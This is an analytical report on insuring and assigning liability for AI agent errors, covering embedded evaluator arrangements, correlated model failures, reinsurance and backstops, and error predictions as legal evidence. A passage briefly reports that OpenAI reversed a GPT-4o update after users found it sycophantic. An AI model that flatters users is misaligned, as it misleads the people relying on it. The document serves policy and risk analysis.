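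A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR found in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot was much more restrictive. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

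| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, in one report |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, on request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
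| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms also restrict what some evaluators can publish. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

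METR's first results show that a company's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the entire review, but it removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it probably contained less confidential information. Evaluators with better access can report more, including more confidential information that the company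 may want to redact.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR disclosed the ties. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, though it doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing access to both companies over a finding.

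Funding could also give an evaluator a reason to distort the predictor. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing, equipment and office space. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and a damaging evaluation result could hurt that work.

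These arrangements address severe risks from advanced models, so an insurer couldn't use them to price payment errors, but it could borrow from their terms. An underwriter needs the error rate, its margin of uncertainty and the test conditions, but not the trade secrets behind them. A contract could bar the developer from redacting those numbers and let the insurer's auditor see the full evidence in confidence, much as OpenAI's board committee will.

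### Models that insurers cannot test

A developer can also deny insurers access to a model by limiting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Gallagher Re calls such restricted models a fourth category, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. If restricted releases become normal and evaluators can't get access, it expects "higher premiums, narrower coverage or both", as quoted in Risk & Insurance.

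An insurer could not reliably price a restricted model by testing a similar one that anyone can use, because models with similar abilities can make quite different errors, as they did in the tests that tried to extract copyrighted text. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on offensive hacking tasks, but a premium for Mythos based on GPT-5.5's errors would still be little better than a guess.

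The insurer could instead send its hidden test invoices to the developer, which would run them and return the answers for marking. The developer would then have seen the test, so the insurer would need new invoices each time. The insurer would also have to trust that the developer had used the right version. An evaluator already working inside the company could run the test and confirm the version.

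Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so missed dangers that arose earlier in development. For everyday payment errors, the final version is the right one to test because customers use that version. An insurer that covers the developer itself also has to consider earlier versions, and would need much deeper access before it could offer a high coverage limit.

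## What happens when many insured systems fail at once?

An insurer with full access to every model could price each invoice agent correctly and still go bankrupt if thousands of agents failed together. Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent. When a clerk at one company misreads an invoice, clerks elsewhere don't become more likely to make mistakes, so an insurer with many customers has fairly predictable losses each year, as in the earlier pricing example.

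When companies replace their clerks with agents built on the same model, the companies' errors become less independent. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

### How one fault reaches thousands of companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on, so two companies that use different models may still depend on the same data centre.

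A single faulty software update can cause outages at many companies at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at $500 million, a figure Xu and colleagues list as disputed. AI model providers have also made unwelcome changes. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic.

Trout and colleagues know of no shared AI failure that has caused a major insured loss. They point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups help most in an outage, which everyone notices. They help less if a model starts misreading account numbers, because developers have no reason to switch until someone notices the errors.

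The losses from a fault depend heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose an update makes the invoice agent's error rate ten times higher for one week, and clerks still catch the same share of errors. The company's expected losses for the year rise from $160,000 to about $188,000, which the premium of $246,000 still covers. If the fault lasts six months, expected losses rise to about $880,000. Criminals could do as much damage in much less time if they found a forged invoice that every agent on the same model would pay.

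Some shared losses can occur without any change in the agents. A court ruling that widened companies' liability could turn thousands of seemingly harmless errors into claims without changing the predicted error rates.

### Why selling more policies stops helping

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show how a shared failure limits diversification. With probability q, the year is bad for everyone and the average customer loses μ₁. Otherwise the year is ordinary and the average customer loses μ₀. In either kind of year, customers' losses are independent.

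The average loss per policy then varies for two reasons. Customers have good and bad luck of their own, which contributes a variance of σ²/N for N policies, where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's losses (taken here to be the same in both kinds of year). The kind of year also varies. The overall mean is μ₀ + q(μ₁ − μ₀), so a bad year is (1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) above it and an ordinary year is q(μ₁ − μ₀) below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)². The total is

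Var(average loss) = σ²/N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

Selling more policies shrinks the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second.

Suppose the average customer loses $20,000 in an ordinary year and $500,000 in a bad one, and q is 1%. The expected loss is 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $24,800. The part of the standard deviation that never diversifies away is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $480,000, or about $48,000. If σ is $40,000, the standard deviation of the average loss is:

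| Policies sold | No shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $62,300 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $47,900 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $47,800 |

Even $48,000 understates the risk, because no actual year is about $48,000 worse than average. The insurer has decades of ordinary years, then one in which it owes 20 times the expected amount.

With 1,000 customers and the same 35% loading as before, the insurer would collect about $38 million a year and owe $500 million in a bad year. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per policy are below the bad-year average, its chance of insolvency stays at or above q as the number of policies grows. To survive a bad year, this insurer needs about $462,000 of capital per policy on top of the premium. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds about $37,000 per policy, roughly doubling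 the premium.

The insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its customers across providers. If three models each serve a third of the customers and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the permanent part of the standard deviation falls from $48,000 to about $28,000. A year with some shared failure becomes three times as likely, but the average loss in a year with one failure is $180,000 instead of $500,000. How much this helps depends on how independently different providers' models fail.

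### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models from different companies. If customers all move to the best available models, their systems may therefore make more of the same errors, even if they choose different providers.

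Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often a whole group of models fails on the same problem. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key could explain some of the shared failures. On coding problems, where answers were checked by running the code, the whole group failed 7.9% of the time.

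Choosing a model from another family may reduce shared errors less than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. Yet both models accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs, against 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, this happened slightly more often in mixed pairs. The rate of these shared errors depended about as much on each model's accuracy as on how different the two models were.

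*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher correlation. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation must come from the questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For agents, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model tested on computer-terminal tasks often failed by repeating steps, ignoring instructions or checking its work poorly.

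These studies show that models fail on the same tasks, but the greater danger to an insurer is that they fail at the same time. If every agent struggles with handwritten invoices, and such invoices arrive at a steady rate, losses are higher but still predictable. But when a difficult task reaches everyone at once, as when a new tax form comes into use or a successful forgery method spreads among criminals, shared weaknesses turn one event into claims from customers of all three providers. A faulty update at one provider, by contrast, needn't affect the others.

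### What an error predictor adds and misses

An error predictor's estimates for two agents don't show how often the two fail together. If the agents' failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both fail on the same task, in the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both agents mishandle 1% of invoices. With independent errors, they both fail on 1 invoice in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.26, they both fail on about 27 in 10,000. A perfectly calibrated predictor would predict a 1% error rate for each agent in either case.

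Chen proves that measuring the correlation between every pair of agents still isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three agents process the same four invoices. Each gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one mistake in common. All three might fail on the same invoice, with each also failing alone on one of the others. Or each pair might share a mistake on a different invoice, with no invoice that all three get wrong. The error rates and correlations are the same in both cases, but all three agents fail together only in the first.

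A predictor can help an insurer estimate the size of a shared failure. The insurer could predict each customer's error rate on a weaker model to estimate what would happen if a provider moved everyone to it. A single run of the insurer's reference invoices would also give early warning about all the customers with the same model and setup.

The probability q is much harder to estimate. Even four years without a major shared failure would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. A predictor trained only on ordinary years would also leave out the chance of a bad year and put the expected loss at $20,000 instead of $24,800.

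The predictor can become a shared source of error. Suppose four insurers of equal size each misjudge their customers' losses by about 30%, in either direction. If they use separate predictors with independent errors, a reinsurer that covers all four faces a combined error of about 15%. If they all use the same predictor, the error stays at 30%. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that buying from several vendors doesn't solve this if their products rest on the same underlying model. Correcting a shared model can also cause problems, because several insurers may raise their reserves or cut cover at the same time. However, insurers that share a predictor also share its development costs, and all benefit when someone fixes a defect.

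Using a language model to mark the training data adds another source of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given too. An error predictor trained on such marks would learn to miss mistakes the agent and the judge share. People should therefore mark at least a random sample of the invoices.

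### Excluding or capping the shared loss

For now, insurers control shared losses mainly through low coverage limits and exclusions for failures at an upstream provider, such as a large outage. These exclusions protect the insurer at little cost, but they leave the customer uninsured for losses that the provider's contract also excludes.

An outage is easy to prove, but a bad update may not be. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 1%. Half the wrong payments would have happened anyway, and usually nothing about a particular payment shows whether it is one of them. The policy could halve every claim from that period, but the two sides would still need to agree on both error rates. Trout and colleagues say such exclusions are unenforceable without suitable logs, and a full investigation may need access to the model, which raises trade-secret and security concerns for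 the provider.

In cyber insurance, disputes over the cause of a loss can last for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024.

A cap avoids most of that argument. If a policy limit reduced the average bad-year payment from $500,000 to $100,000 and barely changed payments in ordinary years, the permanent part of the standard deviation would fall from $48,000 to about $8,000. Customers would bear the other $400,000. The insurer could instead cap its total payments for any one upstream failure at, say, $50 million. If all 1,000 customers claimed, they would get $50,000 each, but a customer couldn't know in advance how many others would share the money. Leung and colleagues expect limits of this kind to appear well before any government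 programme.

### Passing the risk on

Insurers usually pass their largest risks to reinsurers. CSIS argues that pooling doesn't work here because the pool becomes "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". That is true of a pool of only AI risks, but a reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes can still diversify, since a faulty update doesn't make either more likely. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

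Reinsurers struggle to know how much they could lose when many AI systems fail at once. They can limit how many houses they cover on one coast, but AI failures may not have such clear boundaries. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the broker's warning that these failures may spread across industries and countries. Nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on each provider. Insurers could start by recording the model behind every policy and reporting the totals for each model to their reinsurers.

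Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up the full amount in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Tying up the full amount makes this cover expensive, and it makes up only about 0.5% of the cyber market. The bonds also need a trigger that everyone can observe, and Leung and colleagues found no accepted one for AI. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing if a model misread account numbers unnoticed for three months.

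Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear plant operators have one, and it gives each member a reason to check the others' safety. But an AI mutual would have very few members, so a weakness common to all their models could leave nobody to pay claims. It would cover the developers' own liabilities, so a company whose invoice agent failed would gain little from it while the developer's contract caps what the company can recover.

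### A government backstop

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers would not cover a catastrophe alone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal programme that shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London.

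The American nuclear insurance scheme dates from 1957 and has three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, reactor operators collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues prefer this scheme to the terrorism programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy that seems to have encouraged moral hazard. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a little money.

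CSIS also favours the nuclear design but sees limits to the comparison. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. A law would therefore have to specify which failures count, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies it. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect.

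The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to grow as it did for cyber risk. The invoice example partly supports their view. A bad year for 1,000 customers costs $500 million, about the size of the first, fully private layer of nuclear cover. Losses would exceed what Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage only at about 100,000 customers and $50 billion.

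A government backstop can change behaviour even if nobody ever claims on it. CSIS replies to the optimists that if they are right, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. Even then, insurers that expect the government to cover the worst year have less reason to limit how many customers depend on one model, and customers have less reason to pay for a backup. The government could counter this by charging insurers for the backstop, with higher charges for those whose customers mostly use the same provider.

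## What could an error prediction prove in a liability case?

When an AI agent harms someone other than its owner, the victim may sue, and a prediction of the agent's errors could become evidence. Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses the invoice agent to pay its clients' bills. A fraudster posing as a supplier sends new bank details, the agent pays $80,000 of a client's money into that account, and the client sues the firm. The firm's error predictor had estimated a 10% chance that the agent would mishandle that invoice. The firm's liability insurer has to pay if the client wins, so it needs to know how a court would treat that estimate.

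### Carelessness, defects and strict liability

The client would probably sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The client would have to show that the firm should have foreseen the danger, that a reasonable firm would have done more about it, and that doing more would have prevented this loss. The prediction is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Whether the firm was careless depends on what it did after seeing the prediction.

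Product liability concerns the product a company sold rather than how carefully the company behaved. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An error rate of 0.5% proves little by itself, because every product sometimes fails. But if the vendor's own predictor showed that a one-cent check of account numbers would cut the rate to 0.2%, the version without the check would look badly designed. In the US and the EU, this kind of liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would rarely help a client who had only lost money. It matters more for products such as an app that advises patients on their medicines.

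Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A predicted error rate could help a court decide whether a use of AI is abnormally dangerous, because one test is how much risk remains when everyone is careful. If strict liability applies, the client does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove what caused the loss.

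### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, the right-hand side is the expected harm it prevents.

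Suppose the firm's agent causes clients $160,000 of expected losses a year, and a $50,000 review step would halve them. The review would save $80,000, so skipping it looks careless. But the $160,000 includes only insurance claims, and the formula counts all harm to others. If each of the agent's other 980 errors costs a client $100 in fees and staff time, total harm is $258,000, and halving it would save $129,000.

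The answer also depends on what the firm already does. If a clerk checks every invoice with new bank details, as in the earlier pricing example, expected claims are already down to $58,000. The extra review would then cost $50,000 and save about $29,000 in claims. A predictor makes the clerk's cheaper check possible by identifying the risky invoices, and a court may expect more care from a firm that has that option.

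The answer changes if the predicted error rate is wrong:

| True error rate | Expected claims | Saved by the $50,000 review | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $64,000 | $32,000 | No |
| 0.3% | $96,000 | $48,000 | No, but only just |
| 0.5% | $160,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| 0.8% | $256,000 | $128,000 | Yes |

The break-even rate is about 0.31%, so if a prediction of 0.5% is 0.2 percentage points too high, the review would cost more than it saves. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify skipping the review. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%, the review still saves $80,000 on average.

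Uncertainty about the error rate can make it careless not to test. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 0.8%. The review would prevent $41,600 of harm on average, which is less than it costs, so the firm reasonably skips it. But if a test revealed the higher rate, the firm would add the review and prevent $78,000 more harm than the review costs. A 10% chance of that makes a reliable test worth up to $7,800. An audit of 2,000 invoices would find about four errors at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one. If the audit costs $5,000, the Hand formula favours doing it.

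Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and the parties rarely have good figures for both sides of the formula. Error predictors would give the parties one more figure, but the parties could still dispute the cost of each error.

### Whether the carelessness caused this loss

Even if the firm was careless, the client has to show that the carelessness caused this particular loss. In most American civil cases, the client must show that this is more likely than not. The client can usually use the payment log to prove that the agent sent the money, but it is harder to show that the missing review would have stopped the payment.

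If the review catches half of all errors, and nothing sets this one apart, the chance that it would have caught this one is 50%. That isn't more likely than not, so this client loses, as does every other client in the same position. The firm would be negligent under the Hand formula for skipping the review, but it would pay nothing. More detailed evidence can change the outcome. If this error was on an invoice with new bank details, and reviewers catch 80% of errors on such invoices, the client should win.

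Some American states let patients collect part of their damages when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of recovery. Under a similar rule, the client would get $40,000 in the 50% case, but courts have mostly applied the rule only to medical cases.

Courts have long been wary of using general rates to decide individual cases. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night. Only one company had a licence to run a bus line on that street, but the court found this insufficient to hold the company liable, because the bus could have belonged to someone else.

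Courts accept rates more readily in cases about drugs and chemicals, where there may be no other evidence. If an exposure raises the risk of an illness from r₀ to r₁, the share of cases among exposed people that it caused is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁,

which is above one half only if the risk more than doubles. The same formula could apply to a faulty update. If the update doubled the agent's overall error rate, as in the earlier example, the share is exactly half, and the client would narrowly fail to prove that the update caused this loss. But if the error rate on invoices with new bank details rose from 10% to 40%, the share for those invoices is 75%. A predictor that separates kinds of invoice is therefore much more useful in court than an average.

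### Evidence for either side

A low predicted error rate can support a defence, and the legal profession already has a rule of this kind. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check an AI tool's work less closely when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it.

Such testing is scarce. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, examined that state's rules and guidance on AI and found that they repeatedly call for error rates and lists of unsuitable tools, neither of which exists. Officials rely on training, checklists and human review instead. Legal aid programmes have been advised to track their own error rates. Earlier studies found that general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly and commercial research tools 17% to 33%, but those studies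 used different methods and tested older tools.

Williams also points out that human review works only for some errors. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but can find out whether the tool missed an important case only by redoing the research. A defendant who argues that a person checked the work should therefore have to show that checking catches the kind of error that happened.

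A high score that the firm ignored is evidence that it knew about the danger. In the 1970s, Ford's own crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. A California jury awarded a burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensating the victim. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The bookkeeping firm would be in a similar position if it had seen the 10% prediction and paid the invoice without calling the supplier.

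A careful analysis may not protect a company either. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The analysis didn't shield companies from punitive damages, and jurors made larger awards against those that had placed a higher value on a life.

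The score could also give the firm's insurer grounds to deny a claim. Many liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If a predictor forecasts 1,000 errors a year, some harm is almost certain, although nobody knows which clients will suffer it. Insurers that want customers to use predictors should state in the policy that harm from forecast errors doesn't count as expected.

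### Would firms stop predicting?

Negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. A company may therefore be liable even if it never ran an error predictor, though its lawyers might reasonably advise against running one because the results could be used against it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time didn't carry them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an inexpensive safety device. Once reliable error predictors are inexpensive, a court could find a company negligent for not using one, even if most of its competitors don't either. Until then, a company has a decent chance of defending itself by showing that others in the industry don't use them.

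Legal privilege, which lets a party keep some documents from its opponent, would make predicting errors less risky if it covered the predictions. But it mostly protects legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, so it wouldn't cover a routine forecast. A court made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the court found that the bank would have ordered much the same report anyway. In many EU countries, even a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide to the new European rules, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

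Lawmakers could create a legal privilege for error predictions. American hospitals have had one since 2005 for reports of medical errors to patient safety organisations, although it doesn't cover the patient's own records. That privilege works well for sharing lessons, but a broad one for error predictions would deny injured people the best evidence of what a company knew. Companies could also hesitate to show a score to an insurer for fear of losing the protection.

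A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they publish technical details and known limits. Conditions like these can reward paperwork, so a safe harbour for the bookkeeping firm should depend on how the firm responded to high scores, and should lapse when the vendor replaces the model.

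A duty to test removes the advantage of not testing, since a company that ran no predictor would already have broken the rule. It would be expensive for small companies, which could face the same problem as New York's legal aid programmes. Lawmakers could put the main duty on vendors, who can spread the cost over many customers. A company that uses an agent would then only have to check that its own work resembles what the vendor tested. This duty, combined with a modest safe harbour, seems better than privilege. Under the safe harbour, a company that tested the version in use and acted on the results could be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though a victim could still rebut that presumption.

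### Getting a prediction into evidence

Before an American jury hears expert evidence, a judge decides whether it is reliable enough. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering the evidence to show that it probably rests on sufficient data and sound methods, soundly applied to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. New York and some other states focus on whether the field generally accepts the method.

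An error predictor is easy to test, because anyone with marked invoices can compare its forecasts with the results. Relevance is harder to establish, because a predictor that performed well on coding tasks, or on the model the vendor used last year, may be good science without being evidence about this payment. The client would want to show that the predictor was well calibrated on similar invoices. If it gave each of 200 invoices a 10% chance of error, good calibration would usually mean between 12 and 28 errors.

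The firm should keep the version of the predictor it used and the inputs so that the other side's expert can rerun it. A federal rule proposed in 2025 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to a machine's output even when no expert presents it, which could stop a party from avoiding those requirements by submitting only a printed score. Most of continental Europe has no equivalent of *Daubert*, and judges there decide how much weight to give evidence, often with help from a court-appointed expert.

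### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells another firm's AI under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

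The bookkeeping client would gain nothing from this. The rules compensate only people, not companies, for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. They exclude purely financial losses and, to varying degrees, property and data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

If a patient harmed by the medicines app presents a plausible case under the rules, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, which could include its error predictions. The developer may also have to create documents by compiling evidence it already has, according to the European Parliament and Council. Disclosure requests must be proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

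The court must presume that the app was defective if the developer withholds this evidence, if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A predictor could supply some of this evidence. If the app gave wrong answers to 1 in 1,000 questions about adult doses and 1 in 20 about children's doses, the parents of a harmed child would have a good argument that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. But that 5% error rate isn't the chance that the app is defective. A court still has to decide how much safety the public may expect, and warning users that 1 answer in 20 may be wrong wouldn't by itself make the app safe enough.

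The developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what this developer knew. If a published predictor would have revealed the problem with children's doses, the developer can't avoid liability by not having run it. Developers therefore have much less to gain from deliberate ignorance than they do under American negligence law.

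The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. An update can be a substantial modification if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment. Error predictions from before and after a model upgrade could help decide which rules apply.

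Each country has to write the directive into its own law by the same date, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 countries as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a coalition press release, says the German parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

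National laws also differ. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. An insurer may therefore need to charge different prices to cover the same app in different countries.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. That could have helped the bookkeeping client where national law covers financial losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist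 and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new AI liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

### American cases and bills

The US has no general federal AI liability law, so most cases depend on state law, and few so far have involved a measured error rate. A Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, even though it had no evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design.

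Error rates matter more directly in discrimination cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants say that Workday's screening software disadvantaged older people. Workday sells the software, though CSIS presents the case as a test of what happens when a company that uses AI gets sued. The judge let the case proceed partly on the theory that Workday acted as an agent for employers. A claim like this can succeed by showing that a practice disproportionately harms a group, so a predictor that estimated errors separately for older and younger applicants would provide evidence closely related to the central issue.

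The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If the final text covers financial losses, the bookkeeping client might be able to recover them from the model's developer, whose contract with the vendor wouldn't bind the client.

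### Verification organisations and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would give error predictions a formal legal role. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against standards an auditor can apply. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against injury claims. An absolute defence would leave developers little reason to fix problems that appeared after certification, so a presumption of reasonable care would be safer.

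The government could also judge these organisations by their predictions. Each would publish a predicted error rate for every system it certified, and auditors would later measure the actual rate on a random sample of tasks. Organisations whose predictions were consistently too low would lose their licences. This would do more than a code of conduct to counter the pressure to please paying clients.

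The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to carry compulsory liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would help ensure that victims get paid and would keep careful companies in the insurance pool. But a mandate can't make insurers offer a sensible price for a risk they don't understand. Many insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies, and as long as they do, requiring cover could stop small companies from using AI at all. An independent predictor would make the requirement more practical for payment errors, but not for catastrophes.

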